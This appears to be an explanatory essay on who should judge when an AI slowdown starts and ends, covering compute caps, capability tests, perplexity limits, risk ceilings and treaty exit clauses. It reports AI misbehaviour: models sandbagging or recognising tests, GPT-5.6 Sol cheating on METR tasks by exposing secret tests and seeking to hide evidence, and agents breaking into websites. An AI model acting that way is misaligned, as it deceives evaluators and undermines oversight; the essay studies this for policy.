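# Who should judge whether the conditions for starting and ending an AI slowdown have been met

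## What an AI slowdown is and which decisions it requires

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast companies improve frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. It directly concerns only the few companies that develop these models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for some restraint on this development, and each company held back part of its own work.

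Under many proposals, a slowdown would begin when a certain condition is met, for instance that models can do most of the research behind their own successors. It would end when another is met, for instance that researchers can reliably check what such models are doing. Somebody has to decide from the evidence whether each condition holds, and the judge is the person or body whose decision takes effect. As of early December 2026, nobody held that position for the whole industry.

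### How developers build a frontier model, and where they can slow down

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large collection of text and other data through the model, which learns to predict what comes next and so acquires its basic abilities. This takes an enormous amount of compute, which is the computing work of training or running a model, measured in operations or in chips and time. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

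Later training makes the result useful. People, or other models, grade the model's answers, and the developer sets it tasks such as repairing a faulty program and reinforces whatever led to success. During and after this training, staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do, often against a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which extra duties or limits apply. They also watch how the model behaves. This has become harder because a model may be able to tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. Its good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. A developer may sum up the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

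A developer's own staff usually work with a model for a while before the public gets it. This internal use matters more than it once did. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. If that trend goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic says the industry has not reached that point and may never. Release comes last, and the developer can withhold the model from some customers or leave out some abilities.

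Work can slow at any of these points, though the effects differ. A developer can use less compute for pretraining or start it later. Anthropic moved its next large run from November 2026 to January while continuing smaller experiments. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, expects those experiments to make up part of the lost time. A developer can also interrupt training and testing, as OpenAI did in September for its most capable models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Or a developer could wait between finishing a much stronger model and using it to develop the next one. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days.

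By July 2026, US officials had intervened at the release stage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and offer the model in tiers with limited access, because officials considered it about as capable as two Anthropic models whose abilities had already led to restrictions. Such a delay keeps a model from the public, but it does little to slow improvement if the developer's engineers keep using the model to build its successor. An order to "slow down" therefore leaves most of what it requires undecided unless it names the stage it applies to, such as release or internal use.

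### Slowdown, pause and ban

During an AI slowdown, development continues but produces results later. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the campaign phrase "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified level of capability. Amodei (2026) asked for slower improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and added that progress "will still seem fast".

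AI models could keep improving during a slowdown. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models complete about half the time has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person twelve hours. If a slowdown restored the older rate, the best model a year later would handle tasks of about 39 hours instead of 96, which is still more than three times the length Claude Opus 4.6 managed.

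A pause is the extreme case, in which a kind of work stops for a time. Even a pause can be narrow. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known call for one, said it wanted to halt the training of models beyond a certain size, and that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

A permanent ban requires someone to decide which systems it covers, but not when to lift it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A pause with a fixed length also requires no judgment about when to end it, because it ends on a set date. A slowdown that lasts until safety research has caught up requires someone to judge both when to start it and whether the research has caught up.

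The start condition is what must be true for the slowdown to begin, and the end condition is what must be true before anyone relaxes or lifts it. Some writers instead use "stop" and "start" to refer to AI development. Anthropic, for example, writes of laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", meaning that they would stop developing AI. In that usage, a condition for stopping is a start condition for the slowdown, and a condition for starting again is an end condition.

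### Four tasks inside one decision

Deciding on a slowdown involves four acts: setting the criterion, gathering the evidence, judging whether the evidence meets the criterion, and ordering the consequence. People who ask who should decide often treat these as a single act.

Different bodies can make these decisions, as an invented example shows. A parliament passes a law with a list of 100 research tasks, each of which would take a skilled engineer a week. If any model can finish 90 of them without help, its developer must halve the compute it uses for training. A private testing laboratory runs the tasks on a new model, which finishes 86. In nine of the fourteen failures, the model's written reasoning includes a remark that the task looks like a test, so it may have failed those on purpose. The number of tasks it can finish could therefore be anywhere from 86 to 95. As the law requires,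 a panel of five scientists reviews the case, and it finds that the model meets the criterion. The ministry of industry then orders the developer to halve its training compute.

In this story, the panel is the judge if the law obliges the ministry to act on its finding. If the minister may ignore the finding, the minister is the judge and the panel is only an adviser, whatever the law calls them. The testing laboratory has no formal power, but the outcome depended on its decision to report the nine suspicious failures. The wording of the criterion matters as much. If parliament had written "too dangerous" instead of setting a threshold of 90 tasks out of 100, the panel would first have had to decide what counts as dangerous, which is parliament's job.

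Proposals tend not to distinguish these tasks. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments from developers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but asks who would audit the assessments, who would decide what belongs in them, and who would decide whether they are good enough. Those are separate jobs, and deciding who should do one doesn't settle who should do the others. One body can also do all four tasks, as Anthropic did when it delayed its pretraining run. It set a higher standard for safety and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), assessed its own progress, concluded that it had not met the standard, and moved the date. It will do the same again in January if it is still dissatisfied.

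All four tasks come round a second time when somebody wants the slowdown to end. Nothing requires the same bodies to hold them then.

### How the question arose

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Under the letter's loose criterion for going further, developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. The signatories did not say who "we" are, though they wrote that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". They expected labs and independent experts to use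 the time for safety work, but named no body that would declare the work sufficient. Six months was only a minimum, so the letter set no end date either. The question of who would decide stayed theoretical because the leading labs went on training.

Three years later one of those labs raised it again in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which mostly presents evidence that AI already speeds up AI development. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, however, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Favaro and Clark also concede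 that Claude lags well behind people in choosing what to work on.

From this Anthropic concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up. Having that option would not itself slow development. The company expected to join a slowdown if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Verification means that others check whether a party keeps to a limit it has accepted. Anthropic thinks this is unusually hard for AI, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. It also thinks that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab is ahead.

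The essay says a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it specifies none of the three. The only condition it spells out is that rival companies slow down as well. It doesn't say what level of capability should start a slowdown or what level of safety could end it.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later found 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which they said the world lacks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace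 automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

Competition was the reason for going to Washington. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers in its title to the standard model of this problem, in which each party would gain if all held back but loses if it holds back alone.

In September Amodei went further and argued for a slowdown. He also argued for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him about the dangers of a commercial race but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

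On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published statements within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety techniques improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two plans is that the labs would decide by agreement under OpenAI's, while decisions would be made by law under Anthropic's. OpenAI also did not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limits.

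### Whether to slow down at all

The case for a slowdown is that capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, and that time would let those means catch up. But delay can do harm, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A slowdown could also hand the lead to the least cautious developers or to authoritarian states. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a response to the June essay, reported that some people doubt the premise. Others, including Casar, who wants the ban, think a slowdown is far too little. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi replies that this is an argument only against a pause that China does not join, and that the American lead is large enough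 to make even that worry manageable. The case for a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether rivals would join or could be held back, and on whether researchers would use the extra time well. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would notice.

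## Start conditions: what would have to be found for a slowdown to begin

Anthropic's promise to stop if it could no longer build AI safely is hard to apply as a start condition, because it doesn't include anything to measure. A usable condition needs a quantity to watch and a level at which the slowdown begins. The main candidates for that quantity are training compute, model performance on capability tests, AI's role in AI research, serious incidents, and an estimate of the overall risk. Any of them can trigger an unnecessary slowdown or let dangerous work continue at full speed.

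### Training compute and tested capability

Compute is the easiest of these to count. The developer and the owner of the data centre both know how many chips were run and for how long, so an inspector can compare their records. Engineers can also estimate the total before a training run begins, so a compute limit can take effect before the model exists.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Suppose a law starts a slowdown when anyone trains a model with more than 100 units of compute, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. Two years later, a developer could train the model the law was written to catch with only 25 units, and the slowdown wouldn't start. But a company with inefficient methods could trigger a slowdown by using 110 units to train a mediocre model.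 This is already a problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei considers two laws that Congress could pass, according to UA.News. One would limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable. The other would forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of capability without adequate safety measures. Amodei prefers the second, with a regulator setting the levels.

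That means someone has to measure ability. METR's usual measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calls the 50% time horizon. Another option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Lifland and colleagues suggest using something like it and keeping some of the tests private so that developers cannot train for them.

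Outsiders can measure only the versions of a model that the developer gives them access to. Tests can raise a false alarm when a model does well on tidy problems but badly on ordinary, messy work. Missed alarms worry people more. A developer could train its model to do deliberately badly on the tests that matter, or the model could recognise a test and hold back. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually catch deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the developer's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. Evaluators also run out of problems that are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's own staff are finding it harder to measure the abilities that bear most on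 speeding up AI research.

### The part AI plays in AI research

Those abilities get special attention because, in some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. A start condition could therefore be based directly on what AI is doing inside the companies rather than on test scores.

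The start condition could measure AI's share of the work or the speed that AI adds. The share is simple to count but can be misleading. At Anthropic, a trigger set at 80% of merged code would have gone off by May 2026, while people still chose most of what to work on. A trigger based on share could also miss a speedup. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, points out that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If AI systems found a handful of them, progress could jump while AI's share of the work hardly changed.

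The speed of research is closer to what people fear, but to measure how much AI adds to it, a judge has to know how fast research would have gone without AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pretraining results improved much faster in 2026, and that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. An outsider could not check that explanation from the results alone. Only the company has the records that would help, such as who proposed which experiment.

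Lifland and colleagues would begin aggressive slowing at about the point they call Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. No company will face that choice, so a judge would have to infer the answer from surveys or company spending. Lifland and colleagues see a danger in waiting until everyone agrees that Automated Coder has arrived, because developers may have passed more dangerous milestones by then.

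### Serious incidents

A law could require a slowdown to begin after a certain kind of AI incident, so that no one would have to forecast anything. For example, UA.News, citing a Euronews report, says that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into government websites in the United States and Australia and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawmakers would still need to define how serious an incident must be, since a break-in may be due more to a badly configured test than to a dangerous model.

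The developer is usually the first to learn of an incident, and sometimes the only one. Amodei wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents publicly. But if a report can trigger a slowdown, the company that monitors its models most closely will have the most to report and will suffer for it.

A drop in incidents is also hard to interpret, because models may have become safer or better at hiding misbehaviour. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it learned that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour and disclosed it. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

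The worst missed alarm comes from waiting for an incident before starting a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues argue that risks have to be assessed in advance when a single failure would be irreversible, because nobody would be able to act on the lesson afterwards.

### Estimated risk and the AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland and colleagues' paper, regards all these quantities as stand-ins for risk and would prefer a rule that sets a maximum for risk itself. Because such a rule takes time to prepare, the paper lists it last among four options for the US government to adopt roughly in order of difficulty.

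The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running finished models for outside customers (external inference). Frontier training would stop, but employees could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies could stockpile training data. Lifland and colleagues want this only as a stopgap, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

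A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares of compute for particular uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since much work is both. The paper therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions. A company that used that share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The paper suggests starting the safety share at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it, and raising it once the arrangement works. The proposal would also forbid companies to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because they could otherwise use the customer share to improve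 their models.

The government could instead restrict which models companies can use for AI research, and Lifland and colleagues advise choosing either this or the compute shares. Their best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Unusually for a start condition, this rule could be in force from the first day. It would have little effect while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as a new one, but it would become a severe restriction once each model greatly speeds up work on the next. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

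Under the preferred option, several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk that a company's work creates over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and might require that average to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company over the limit would have to become safer or slow down. It could, for instance, switch to a method that needs ten times the compute but is easier to monitor, a change that none of the other rules would reward.

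The paper gets to 1% through an illustration. It assumes that AI would need a year and a half at full speed to go from Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that this would carry a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control. Lifland and colleagues suppose that the risk ceiling could lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this comes to about 1% per company per month. The arithmetic is roughly right, since three companies that each ran an independent 1% monthly risk for eighteen months would together reach 42%. Lifland and colleagues call this level of risk enormously high. They say US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Converted to an hourly rate, 1% a month is about 14,000 times that.

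It is unclear whether anyone can produce such a number reliably. METR's existing risk report on the AI companies, which Lifland and colleagues cite as a forerunner, contains no numerical estimates. Averaging the estimates also involves a less visible choice about how much weight each assessor gets. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.1%, the equally weighted average is 1.1% and the company must act. If the most pessimistic assessor counts half as much as each of the others, the average is 0.9% and the company need not act. Companies would have good reason to press for the second weighting. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined developer would find hard to game, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. Minimum compute shares are cruder, but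 cheating on them is easier to prove.

The authors disagree about when to start. Some think aggressive slowing today would clearly be good on balance, and others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. An early start would help institutions learn how to carry out a slowdown and would set a precedent. It might also use up part of the American lead over China, and most of the time it added would come while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less valuable. All of the authors favour trying a moderate version immediately.

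### OpenAI's rising limits and perplexity

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out the two principles behind the rising limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November. The first is that limits should exist even for a perfectly aligned system, since humans could still lose control of it. The second is that a developer that reaches a capability threshold should go past it only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Reaching a threshold would thus be the condition for starting a slowdown, and demonstrating the safeguards would be the condition for ending it. The test at the first threshold would centre on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

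To place the thresholds OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a passage of two tokens. One model gives the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16, the square root (because there are two tokens) is 1/4, and the inverse of that is a perplexity of 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. For a passage of *n* tokens the formula is

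perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which for the two models here would be about 1.39 and 0.69. Lower is better.

OpenAI calculates its scores on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. After an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-open mathematical questions began to come one after another.

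Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI draw out an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so the progress to track is progress in prediction. This makes perplexity attractive for a start condition, since a capability test can only find abilities that somebody thought to test for. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would apply whether or not anyone tested for them. He wants developers to commit to a first such limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

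Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes four caveats from Pachocki about perplexity. Developers use different test texts and training data mixtures, so their scores are not directly comparable, though he believes they could find a way to compare them. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also misses progress outside pretraining, above all the step-by-step reasoning that has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity at all.

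He also cautions that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable in principle, so the score has a floor above zero, and near that floor a small improvement may mean a large jump in intelligence. Going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but an eighth if it were 0.30. A regulator choosing between 0.70 and 0.65 as a limit would not know which case applied.

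Perplexity does not capture gains from later training, and those gains have been large. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. A start condition based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Since GPT-5.3 the scores have been improving again, and quickly. But Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

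Microsoft's AI chief says the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki has not proposed a figure or a date for the first limit. Perplexity looks useful as one warning sign among several, but as the only trigger it would already have failed. Mowshowitz is probably right that each company's own trend is worth publishing even before anyone can compare companies.

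### One model, three readings

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a judge applying a threshold to real data may have to deal with a model that cheats on the tests. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

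The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts. Suppose a law required a slowdown to begin when any model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a figure invented for this example.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Has the model reached 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
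| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The model and the test runs are the same in every row. Only the scoring rule differs, and it decides whether the slowdown begins.

Each rule has some justification. A model that stole the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But a cheated attempt also doesn't show that the model would have failed honestly, which is a reason to discard it. And if the threshold is meant to catch dangerous systems, the ability to break into the test is itself impressive and worrying. When the result serves as an alarm, METR's standard method has the odd effect of making a model appear less capable the more it cheats. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so a tester could change the verdict without changing the scoring.

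The law would also have to set how certain the judge must be. If a slowdown requires the whole interval to lie above 40 hours, the 71-hour reading is not enough, because its interval starts at 13. If development may continue only when the whole interval lies below 40 hours, even the 11.3-hour reading narrowly fails to meet the standard.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. A finding about 40 hours therefore depends heavily on a small part of the suite. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks.

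METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable way for experts to work, but it means METR made an overall judgment instead of applying a threshold.

### Why evidence alone does not settle the question

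Better measurement would narrow these gaps, but people would still disagree about when to act. Suppose a judge must choose between starting a slowdown and carrying on, and believes there is a probability *p* that carrying on is dangerous. Let *C* be the loss from a needless slowdown, such as treatments arriving later. Let *L* be the net loss from missing a needed slowdown, which is the harm it would have prevented minus the losses it would have caused.

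Slowing down is a mistake when there is no danger, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Carrying on is a mistake when there is danger, so its expected cost is *pL*. The judge should slow down when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold that the probability has to exceed. If a missed slowdown is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

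Two judges can read the same reports, both put the danger at 5%, and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they differ on how much worse a missed slowdown would be than an unnecessary one. If *C* is the loss from an unnecessary slowdown, both judges calculate an expected loss of 0.95*C* from slowing down. The judge who thinks a missed slowdown is 99 times as bad calculates an expected loss of 4.95*C* from carrying on, and so slows down, while the judge who thinks it is nine times as bad calculates 0.45*C* and carries on.

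More evidence helps only if it moves both judges' estimates past one of the two bars. Suppose a new test gives an alarming result that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Both judges should then raise their estimate from 5% to about 9.5%, and they still disagree. A reassuring result would have to be more than five times as likely without the danger as with it to bring both estimates below 1%. METR's results vary by a factor of more than twenty depending on the scoring rule, so results like these can hardly provide evidence that strong.

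The bar also depends on how well a slowdown would work, because *L* counts only the harm that slowing down would avert, minus the cost of the slowdown. For the cautious judge, that harm is 100 times *C*, so *L* is 99 times *C*. If rivals carried on and a slowdown could avert only half as much harm, *L* would fall to 49 times *C* and the bar would double to 2%. Disputes about China are partly about how much harm a slowdown could avert.

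### Whether experts can supply the probability and politicians the costs

The formula suggests a division of labour in which experts estimate *p* and a parliament or other political body decides how bad each mistake is, since scientific training gives nobody special authority to weigh a later cure against a small chance of catastrophe. The experts would report an estimate, such as 5%, without having to say whether to slow down. That would depend on how the estimate compared with the threshold the politicians had set.

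Philosophers of science have argued over a similar proposal since the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because deciding whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who settles on a probability must already have decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

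METR's three readings illustrate Rudner's point. A missed alarm is more likely if cheating counts as failure, and a false alarm is more likely if it counts as success. METR did not choose its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, with a slowdown in mind. But if a law made a slowdown depend on the result, using that method would tilt the decision towards continuing development before any politician had weighed the two risks.

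The same problem affects estimates of risk, starting with how the event being estimated is defined. Lifland and colleagues discuss when an AI takeover should count as irreversible. That point could come when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only when more than a billion people are dead. Experts who agreed about everything else would give very different probabilities for those two events.

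How much a needless slowdown would hurt the United States is partly a factual question, so politicians would need experts for it too. The harm depends on how fast China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues estimate that this would take about a year if American development halted completely.

A weaker form of this division of labour is still worth having. A political body can fix the larger choices in advance, including how to score cheating, which event to estimate and how to weight the assessors. For choices that nobody foresaw, experts can report the result under each reasonable method, as METR did. If every method puts the probability on the same side of the bar, the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. If the methods fall on both sides, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol and the invented 40-hour threshold, choosing a method decides whether to slow down, so whoever has the authority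 to weigh the consequences should make that choice.

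## End conditions: deadlines, criteria and what happens when no one can decide

Ending a slowdown raises the same choices as starting one, but there may be less evidence by then. A start condition concerns models that companies have built or are about to build, while an end condition mostly concerns models that the slowdown has kept them from building, and the judge has to decide whether building those would be safe.

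Older treaties give little guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on arms control and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them names an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

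### Relaxing a limit and ending it

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model. His "relaxation conditions" are conditions for raising the cap, and his "termination conditions" are conditions for ending the agreement permanently. Termination is the extreme case of relaxation, since a high enough cap restricts nobody.

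Ending the agreement requires a much broader finding than raising its cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 100 units. To raise it to 200, a judge has to find that people can handle models trained with up to 200 units, but to end the agreement, the judge has to find that people can handle models trained with any amount of compute.

Some rules need no separate end condition. Under the risk ceiling that Lifland and colleagues prefer, a company that has slowed down may speed up again once its estimated risk is back under the limit. Finke thinks limits on dangerous abilities could work similarly. He still prefers a compute cap with conditions for relaxing it, because nobody has found a way to define an ability limit that a determined company couldn't get around.

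### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests. The first is accuracy, which means that a condition is met when, and only when, people have dealt with the risks that prompted the agreement. It also has to stay accurate under pressure, because companies would try to satisfy its wording regardless of its intent, and opponents of AI might try to keep it unmet even after development had become safe. The second is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell that the condition is met and trusts the evidence. The third is preservation of sovereignty, which means that a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, since a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. The fourth is precedent, which means that similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

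He then grades seven kinds of condition:

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No end condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
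| Withdrawal by one country after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Finke grades the precedent for having no end condition as low in his text but medium in his table, so the grade is uncertain. Conditions to be specified later get no grade for accuracy or verifiability because nobody has written them yet. The model for specifying conditions later is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer but did not adopt binding limits until two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

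A fixed deadline is easy to verify but inaccurate, because the date arrives whether or not anybody has made AI safer. Companies that expected the deadline to hold could spend the slowdown preparing a burst of development for the day after, and everyone with an interest in the renewal would know when to lobby. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 had a similar weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for it. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause would have expired with little changed.

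Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that lowers the risk, from alignment research to a society's ability to cope with cyberattacks and lost jobs. As an end condition, it scores high on accuracy because it concerns the danger itself, but somebody has to judge how much preparation is enough, and Finke suggests a council of experts. Governments could ask the council for the overall chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. They might then reject its answer because they worry about different things, such as mass unemployment rather than AI escaping control, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. Governments could instead ask the council to judge whether a list of specific research problems had been solved. That would make the answer clearer, but a danger that nobody had listed might remain after every problem was solved.

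The "medium" rating for verifiability may be too high. Anyone can check that a council voted yes, but checking whether it was right is far harder. Anthropic's delayed training run shows the same problem on a small scale. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. An auditor could confirm that number without learning how many remain.

The absence of incidents also seems harder to verify than its "high" rating suggests, because it is often unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. Someone who wanted the slowdown to continue could also stage incidents. Finke's more serious objection is that a period without incidents under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

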